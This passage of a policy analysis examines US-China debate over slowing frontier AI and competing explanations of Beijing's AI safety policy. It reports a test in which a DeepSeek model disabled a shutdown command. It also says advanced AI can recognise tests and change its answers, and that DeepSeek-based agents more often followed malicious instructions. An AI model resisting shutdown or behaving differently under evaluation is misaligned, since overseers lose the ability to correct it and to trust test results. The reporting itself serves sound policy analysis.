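Only a few companies in two countries could carry out a slowdown, and they could start without waiting for the rest of the world. Even in APEC, which has 21 members, far fewer than the United Nations, negotiators argued about terminology until the last moment. Beijing does not strictly insist on working through the United Nations. Singer and colleagues took China's network of AI safety institutions as a sign that it was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, and the incident channel with Washington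 is bilateral. The United States and China could also agree on something first and bring it to the United Nations afterwards.

Gao's proposal to target dangerous systems instead of progress as a whole is the strongest of the four arguments. A general slowdown would also delay useful models, including many that pose no risk of escaping control. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, which has both strict safety rules and steady innovation.

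Xue Lan gave the best reply while moderating the same discussion. According to Free Press Journal, he warned that even a leading developer might be unable to tell beforehand which of its models would break their limits. If so, some models banned for rewriting their own goals would be identified only after training. Regulators do not let an airline carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until it has passed its tests, however long they take. The aviation comparison can therefore also support Amodei, although AI has no comparable set of agreed tests.

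Gao and Amodei may disagree less than the headlines suggest. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement applies to one dangerous process, and Gao's restrictions would probably cover some of the systems that use it. They would still disagree about what to do when nobody can tell whether a system is dangerous. Amodei would slow down until someone could tell, whereas Gao seems to want evidence of danger before slowing down.

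Some industry insiders say Chinese AI is not yet advanced enough to raise alarm about systems going rogue, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that some Chinese models were capable enough to "cause some real trouble". Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety start-up, tested a recent lightweight DeepSeek model and found it clearly safer than earlier ones. Yet in some tests where the model was warned of a shutdown and given no clear instructions on how to respond, it disabled the shutdown command and kept working. Although this happened in tests of a lightweight model, it suggests that loss of control is not an exclusively American problem.

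### The American argument that China will not slow

Trump has rejected a slowdown for much the same reason that Su gives for China. He told CBS News in November that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States "in a deep second position". He also said that China had no guardrails, except that whatever Xi says goes. That is wrong in general, since China has strict rules on content and rules on much else. It is closer to the truth for dangerous capabilities, because no binding Chinese rule is known to have held back a frontier model over them.

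Amodei's version allows for more caution. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, quotes him in the newsletter ChinaTalk as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If American companies were eight months ahead, for example, they could spend up to eight months on extra precautions before China caught up, assuming China did not slow down too. He wants a larger lead because it would allow more time for precautions.

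Qian's main criticism is that nobody has specified how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington, no one seemed to have a clear answer. Judging by US policies, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If no lead is ever large enough, "get ahead first" can always be used as an argument against slowing down.

She attributes this partly to what she calls the "but China" bundle, six popular reasons for thinking that China is catching up or winning. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and three its use (commercialisation, open-weight models and diffusion). She objects that people add these advantages together even though many have little bearing on who has the most capable models. She also says they mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements, an error that anyone reading the 2030 goal could make.

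Qian accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and more power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory. She also points out that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. She cites an estimate that the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power used for the first stage of training, which relies on this raw text, will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026. Having a lot of raw data may therefore help a country less than it used to.

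Qian's evidence on talent is less convincing. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, which is evidence against a mass return. But the sample leaves out researchers who trained in China and never left, and DeepSeek's success is often attributed to people like them. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. That could be a sign of weakness, but DeepSeek might also be unusually efficient, since it stays within months of the frontier with so few people.

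Qian is right that talk of a race needs a stopping point, but her argument doesn't show that the United States could slow down safely for long. China can be well behind on every benchmark and still catch up during a two-year pause. She does show that Washington has some time to use and that many of the usual reasons for not using it are poor.

### How each refusal supports the other

American opponents of a slowdown say that China would not join one, and they can quote a Chinese adviser's statement that "development is paramount". Officials in Beijing can point to Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" and to the new chip rules as evidence that Washington cares more about winning than about safety. Each side is mostly right about the other, and each makes the other's position easier to defend at home. A politician in either country who proposed slowing down first would have to explain why the rival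 could be trusted.

Amodei's plan has the same problem. Chip controls may widen the American lead, which gives US companies more time to slow down on their own. But they also lead Beijing to see a slowdown as a form of containment, which makes a joint slowdown less likely. The News International reports that some analysts already see the controls as a slowdown that Washington imposes on China alone. A joint slowdown would be far more valuable than the time gained from chip controls, because it could last longer than any American lead.

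A unilateral pause by the US might shrink the American lead less than Amodei's reasoning implies. If Chinese companies improve their models partly by distilling American ones, as the US agencies allege, they would have less to copy when American companies slowed down, so some of China's progress would slow too, even without an agreement. The effect would be small if Chinese developers can improve mostly by their own efforts, and neither government has published enough to settle whether they can.

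An agreement to slow frontier AI would depend on verification as much as trust. Training runs are harder to monitor than missiles because they leave few signs that outsiders can see, and a company could keep its best model in-house. With a large lead, the United States could tolerate some undetected cheating by China, but a lead of a month or two would require almost perfect monitoring. China would be in a worse position if American companies cheated, because it is already behind and would fall further behind without knowing why.

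This helps explain which proposals succeeded in September. Governments can hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel without letting inspectors into laboratories, though they have to trust each other to report honestly. Qian told AFP that binding agreements on specific standards might be difficult in the short term, and that she expected more from exchanges in which researchers from the two countries compare evaluations of AI systems.

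Even those exchanges would face obstacles. Xiaojian Li, chief executive of Fangcun, one of the few independent testers in China, warned that advanced AI can recognise a test and change its responses. Chan said Chinese laboratories fear revealing anything that might harm their reputations. Li thinks DeepSeek has put much more effort into safety without announcing it, so American officials could easily underestimate how careful the company has been.

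Gong suggested that the two governments start more modestly, by aligning their definitions of an AI accident and deciding which incidents each must report. Neither would have to slow down to do this. If one then promptly reported an embarrassing incident, the other would have some evidence that it keeps its word. Both would need such evidence before agreeing to anything as demanding as a slowdown.

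## How analysts explain the mix of caution and acceleration

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing worries more about faked videos or runaway AI, and about why its worry has not slowed development. Officials with either fear could call it *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", and could support AI Plus. An American negotiator would need to make different offers to officials who fear faked videos and those who fear runaway AI.

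Many of these analysts work for organisations with a stake in the answer. They are also not fully independent of each other. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment co-wrote the main studies behind three of the accounts below, and his colleague Matt Sheehan co-wrote two of those.

### Control before safety

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project argues that Chinese officials mainly weigh speed against the Party's control of information, data and society, and only secondarily against the safety of the models. Lee's best evidence is the essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in which he begins with political security and does not ask for slower development.

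Lee also argues that Chinese developers have an incentive to focus more on preventing politically sensitive answers, which can put them out of business, than on a catastrophe that may be years away. The scientists who worry about such catastrophes have much less power than the security and industrial ministries. Lee also finds little sign of support for restraint in the armed forces' public doctrine, because "intelligentization", the use of AI in warfare, became a formal military objective in 2019.

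Some of the tests for Chinese models support Lee's view. China Media Project examined sample questions that a seller marketed as a supplement to a national standard on generative AI. One of the bodies that drafted the standard helped write them. The questions test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public artwork as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism". A model could answer all of them correctly and still help a hacker.

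If Lee is right, China's strictest binding rules will continue to cover content and data, and regulators will not hold back a model that complies with political content rules for being too good at hacking. The public record so far fits both predictions.

Fear of uncontrolled information doesn't explain the recent rise in concern well. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a chatbot answers one user at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan does much less damage than a viral post. It suggests officials may have relaxed a little for this reason. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Faked videos spread like other posts, but concern about them doesn't explain why officials now also warn about models escaping test environments.

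*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, presents a harsher version of the argument. It claims that the Party treats AI as a tool for political control, economic dominance and great-power competition, and that the worst risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds it. CNAS studied models from seven Chinese developers and concluded that they align more closely with the Party's ideology with each release.

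The Jamestown Foundation reports that this alignment can persist when Chinese models are used abroad. Some foreign firms tried to remove pro-Party bias from a DeepSeek model, though not all succeeded, and others did not try. This is good evidence that Chinese models carry censorship abroad, but it doesn't show that Beijing promotes them in order to spread censorship.

CNAS also cites a US government test in which agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is a reason for users to be careful, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the Party firmly controls AI, since a government so concerned with control should dislike agents that strangers can redirect. Haste or neglect by the developer seems a more likely cause than state design.

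CNAS wrote for American officials and recommends, among other things, that the US assess the risks of each major Chinese AI release within 72 hours. Even if CNAS is right about what Chinese AI might do to the United States, it may not have explained why Chinese officials themselves are worried about AI.

### A technology like electricity

Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, thinks China's leaders see AI as a very useful general-purpose technology that ordinary regulation can manage. He told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", not a "god-in-a-box".

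As evidence, Tse cites Chinese policy's focus on harms that are already happening to people. For example, the rules on AI-made likenesses forbid creating an avatar of a person without that person's consent. In Tse's view, combining caution with acceleration needs no special explanation, because governments have long promoted cars while requiring brakes and driving licences.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have limited computing power, so they think the point at which progress could escape human control is still far off. Policymakers seem to agree, and Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown to prevent a crisis they do not expect soon.

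Other specialists say people in the two countries interpret the same news differently. Sheehan told the journalist Derek Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident into a story about whether AGI is close, whereas China's leaders have no such conclusion in mind. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) also quotes Zilan Qian, who writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge through robots and contact with the physical world. Robots take time to build and test, so anyone who expects this has less reason to fear a sudden leap in software.

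If Tse is right, Beijing will probably regulate AI by use and tighten the rules after accidents. He says that "warning shots" and the pace of automated AI development have already made AI risk a higher priority. In one such warning, a small team in California said it had used AI to build a "worm", a self-spreading attack program, that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, the messaging app that 1.4 billion people use each month. The team did not release the worm, but Chan says the episode gave the Chinese pause.

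Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute partly disagrees, and told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most observers believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot say that AGI is their goal, and other laboratories have talked about recursive self-improvement on earnings calls. Both men could be right, since Tse is describing the government. In that case, regulators who expect AI to be something like electricity would be supervising companies that are trying to build AGI.

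Chorzempa adds that Chinese laboratories think they can rely on American work on alignment and security. This would explain how a company can pursue AGI while showing little worry. The assumption is risky because American laboratories may not solve the problem, may not publish the solution, or may find one that works only on their own models.

The comparison with cars has its own weakness, because regulators learned to make cars safer from many accidents that each harmed a limited number of people. That method would fail if nobody could contain the first serious AI accident. Concordia AI works with Chinese laboratories and needs good relations with officials, so Tse has some reason to call the officials' approach sensible, but his description fits the published rules well.

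### Growing agreement on severe risks

Sheehan and Singer believe China's AI policy community increasingly shares Western experts' concern about severe risks, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan had already described safety as a higher priority for Beijing, but warned that geopolitical competition still shaped how officials approached it.

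*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) relies mainly on the second version of TC260's framework. The framework's drafters warned that terrorists could gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI systems that search for outside information. For extreme situations, they proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let people halt a system at once. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote a Chinese explainer of the framework, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes and wrote that it brought existential risks into policy considerations.

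Sheehan and Singer asked whether TC260 had written the framework for foreigners. Its purpose was probably mainly domestic, although TC260 published an official English translation. TC260 released the framework during China's own cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, where Beijing instead promoted cooperation on spreading AI. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks, which diplomats would hardly notice.

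Agreement among scientists goes back further. In 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave a full day of its annual conference to the risks of AGI for the first time, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). That November Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive, called for 10% of AI capital to go to safety. But Fu Jie, one of the few researchers in China then working on AI safety, estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on it, partly because he could not get enough funding.

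The scientists may also agree less than their joint statements suggest. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows the comments of three of them over several years and finds their views broadly reasonable but sometimes vague on the details. Scientists who sign the same statement about extinction risk can still disagree about what regulators should do now.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has collected Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing would coordinate. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) has 11 entries. In one from 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations says people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In another from 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warns the World Economic Forum about "reckless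 competition" between countries.

These statements are real, but the selection favours MIRI's case. All six entries from Chinese officials or official documents come from diplomacy or international events. The only entry about a domestic Party decision is The Economist's interpretation of the 2024 plenum. MIRI also dates China's willingness to engage on global AI governance to 2017, citing the State Council's AI plan from that year, but doesn't mention that the same plan set the 2030 goal. Being willing to discuss rules is also very different from being willing to stop developing AI.

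Western arguments about AI risk have reached ordinary Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* estimates that more than a million people read coverage of each of two long Western essays on advanced AI, "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology". But the article found only two state-affiliated bodies, a news outlet and a think tank, that had discussed any of the four essays it tracked. Wide readership in the technology industry is therefore weak evidence that the essays influence the government.

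Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that much of the Chinese technology and policy community was sceptical of the 2026 calls for a slowdown but had not rejected the idea. Some doubted Dario Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In private, a few influential policy figures expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing development as one response.

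Sheehan and Zhuang also noted that several American calls for a slowdown, including one from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, had come out in June and July. Chinese media covered them, but the government did not respond officially until September, when Amodei combined the proposal with a demand for tighter chip controls and a warning about the Party. This supports their view that officials were mostly answering the attack on China. However, Amodei's essay was also much more prominent, and silence about the earlier proposals does not imply approval.

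If experts' concern is spreading to the government, severe risks, which voluntary frameworks now cover, should begin to appear in standards and then in binding rules. Sheehan and Singer do not claim that this has happened. They write that control of political content has driven China's binding rules so far, and that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk.

Companies have started to act first on AI safety. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6%. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests for frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese company. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Zhipu (Z.ai) reviewed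 the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

Thorbecke attributes the change partly to debates abroad and to pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life of an AI system. A company that expects such a law has a commercial reason to start testing early. The new reports are therefore better evidence that companies expect stricter rules than evidence that their managers have come to fear AI.

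### A seat in the negotiations

A less flattering explanation is that the government supports safety work mainly to gain a place in international discussions about AI. Singer and colleagues think this is probably why the government backs the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they call "a passport to important conversations".

In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. If the Chinese government had urgently wanted to know whether its companies' models were dangerous, it would probably have funded staff to test them.

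The government may want influence, while the experts may want safety. Andrew Yao, for example, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". The association can partly serve both aims, because it gives experts like him a platform and gives the government representatives whom foreign scientists respect.

In 2025 Singer and colleagues proposed a test based on how seriously China's leaders discussed frontier safety at that July's World AI Conference and whether concrete commitments followed. According to MIRI's collection, Premier Li Qiang called at the conference for a global governance framework as soon as possible. A government seeking influence over the rules would be expected to make that call, but a government worried about frontier AI might do the same.

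The Jamestown Foundation notes that China's proposals for global governance prioritize sovereignty, state control and cooperation between governments. Such a system would suit Beijing whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous.

The desire for influence abroad cannot explain safety work that foreigners never see. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, which wins China no credit. But DeepSeek is a company, so its testing is weak evidence of the government's motives. TC260's unglamorous work on domestic standards is a stronger counterexample.

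Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests how American officials could judge whether their Chinese counterparts are serious about AI risk. He says they should not simply believe claims to take a risk "very seriously", but that detailed discussion often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and worked on safeguards. He would end the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety promises for looser chip controls. The test would work best on technical staff, since a well-briefed diplomat could probably sound serious for the length of a meeting.

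Sheehan and Singer have a stake here too. Singer organises unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, and both their recommendations depend on such contacts being worthwhile. But Singer, with Elmgren and Guest, has also published evidence that the association is mostly a diplomatic tool, which makes his more hopeful claims easier to trust.

### Officials, courts and companies with different aims

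Samm Sacks of New America thinks no single motive explains Chinese AI policy, because officials, courts, companies and scientists want different things. She accepts that Party control is central to that policy, but she disagrees with Western commentators who tell her that Americans want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Party.

Sacks's evidence includes court rulings for workers who lost their jobs to AI, rules on companion chatbots and a CAC-linked report on frontier risk. She also describes how the public can influence policy. When Baidu launched a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan, taxi drivers who feared for their income protested, and the country's leaders noticed. She writes that Chinese rules often follow such incidents because the Party must show some response to society to keep its authority.

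Worry about jobs seems to have spread in a similar way. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that it has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. The Party is also concerned that the public is worried. An official might therefore restrict an AI project to protect workers, to prevent a protest, or both, and the rule would look the same in each case.

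If Sacks is right, Chinese policy should remain uneven, with courts and ministries acting at different speeds and new rules following the most recent problem. This prediction fits the past three years well, but it would also fit almost any large country, and very few events could prove it wrong.

The range of opinion also has limits. Lawfare describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University law professor who warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Chinese experts can disagree in public about how dangerous a model is, but they take a much greater risk if they call the state's own use of AI dangerous.

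Sacks wants the United States to adopt its own safeguards, and she thinks American opponents use a caricature of China to block them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes her as saying that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Her position gives her a reason to stress whatever China does well. But American technology companies have at least as strong a reason to present China as reckless, since they can use the supposed race to argue against regulation.

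### What Chinese scholars emphasise

Chinese scholars who explain the policy tend to start from China's position relative to the United States. In 2023 the law professor Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the softened generative AI rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" (the Carnegie Endowment's translation). On this view, loosening a rule can itself be a security measure, so caution and acceleration are not opposites.

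Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China and the United States are "developing a more realistic and shared understanding" of AI risks. Sun also said China fears the United States may use "security" to restrict Chinese technological development. Sun agrees with Sheehan and Singer about the risks, and attributes the lack of cooperation to Chinese distrust of American motives.

In the *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes several Chinese experts who argue that Americans for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing China. The claim has some basis, because politicians on one side and Amodei on the other all said they wanted to stay ahead. But the experts treat a disagreement about whether AI might escape human control as if it were only about China. Experts quoted in a state newspaper are also unlikely to say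 that Beijing has underestimated a danger.

### Cycles of confidence

Singer and Sheehan theorize that China's AI policy moves in cycles, with the leadership tightening control when it feels technologically and economically strong and loosening control when it feels weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Technology, as leaders saw it | Economy | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
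| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules, AI law delayed |
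| From early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Mixed |

The theory best fits the years after ChatGPT, when the government loosened its draft rules on generative AI. It fits the first period less well, since growth was steady and rules were few. Leaders then thought China was behind, so technological confidence may matter more than the economy. Officials had also had little time to write rules for a new technology.

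The two conditions have diverged since DeepSeek's success. Chinese models looked strong in early 2025, but investment in the country's AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year. Singer and Sheehan said this made policy harder to predict, but they expected more control if the economy improved. In 2026 the government issued rules on companion chatbots and began work on a mandatory standard for AI agents, although youth unemployment was still high. Confidence in the technology may be enough to bring stricter rules, or officials may have been responding to new products and incidents.

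The theory depends on how strong China's leaders believe the country is, which outsiders have to infer. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, even as people kept describing China as catching up. The theory predicts looser rules if Xi believes the evaluations than if he believes China is catching up. Four periods in nine years are also too few to establish a cycle.

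Tighter control can protect Chinese technology without making AI models safer. During the latest period, for example, some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to surrender their passports because they knew things the state might treat as secrets.

### Predictions that can be checked

Some future events would favour one explanation over another. For each explanation, the table lists what it predicts, what it could not easily explain, and the public evidence available by early December 2026.

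| Explanation | Expected | Hard to explain | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control before safety | The strictest binding rules stay on content and data | Regulators delay a politically obedient model because of its hacking skill | No confirmed delay of this kind |
| A technology like electricity | Rules for each use, tightened after accidents | A capability threshold in law before any serious accident | No threshold, and new rules mostly follow visible problems |
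| Growing agreement | Mandatory frontier tests with published results, then a threshold in law | Severe risks stay in voluntary texts for years | Some companies publish tests, but no rule clearly requires them |
| A seat in the negotiations | Declarations, dialogues and bodies that face abroad | Costly safety duties with no foreign audience | Many declarations, and a domestic agent standard in preparation |
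| Different aims | Courts and ministries move at different speeds | One law that imposes the same priorities on all of them | No comprehensive AI law |
| Cycles of confidence | Tighter rules when technology and economy are both strong | Strict new limits when both are weak | Strong technology, a weak economy and some tighter rules |

The most informative event would be a regulator ordering a company to delay a model's release because of a dangerous capability. Zhipu's staged release of GLM 5.3 does not qualify, because the company chose it. Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed and added guardrails to its latest flagship, but a company may keep a model closed just to earn more from it. Regulators could also order a delay privately, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence than the lack of a law.

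A capability threshold in law would be easier to see, and it would strongly support Sheehan and Singer's account if it applied to models inside laboratories, where officials have little reason to intervene for the sake of censorship or diplomacy. A threshold that covered only public services would be more ambiguous evidence. The mandatory standard on agents, due by the end of 2027, will be an earlier test because its drafters have to decide whether it covers loss of control or only ordinary cybersecurity.

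Published tests are the least useful of these signs. Foreign customers and investors may ask for them. If Chinese companies publish results only when their models do well, the number of reports could rise quickly without anyone becoming more careful.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these accounts can be true together because they are about different people. Yao can fear extinction while the foreign ministry values the access he brings, and Chen can worry about rumours while a court protects a dismissed worker. The theory of cycles is compatible with nearly all of them because it concerns the timing of officials' actions rather than their fears.

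The strongest versions of these explanations do conflict. If CNAS is right that the Party erases the boundaries between state, military and private business, the differences Sacks describes can't matter much. The court rulings and the companies' complaints about compliance support Sacks on this point, though Lee is right that every institution ultimately answers to the same Party leadership. Safety work also can't exist only to win influence abroad, because TC260 would then have no reason to turn its framework into detailed domestic standards.

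A leader who shared Yao's fear that AI might eliminate humanity would not be content to regulate it like cars, the approach Tse describes. Beijing's actions so far fit Tse's explanation much better. Growing agreement with Western experts could change Beijing's approach, most likely by persuading leaders that the danger will arrive sooner than they had assumed. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, already says that recursive self-improvement will need international cooperation to keep the whole world safe.

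Lee distinguishes between control and safety, but the two overlap. Thorbecke argues that a Party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked, and Sheehan and Singer write that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. A leader who cared only about staying in power could therefore sincerely want to prevent loss of control over AI.

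The two motives would lead to different policies on harm outside China. A government concerned only with its own power would restrict agents at home but might still let companies release open-weight models that criminals could use against foreign hospitals. One concerned about safety in general would stop those releases too, even if that somewhat reduced China's influence abroad.
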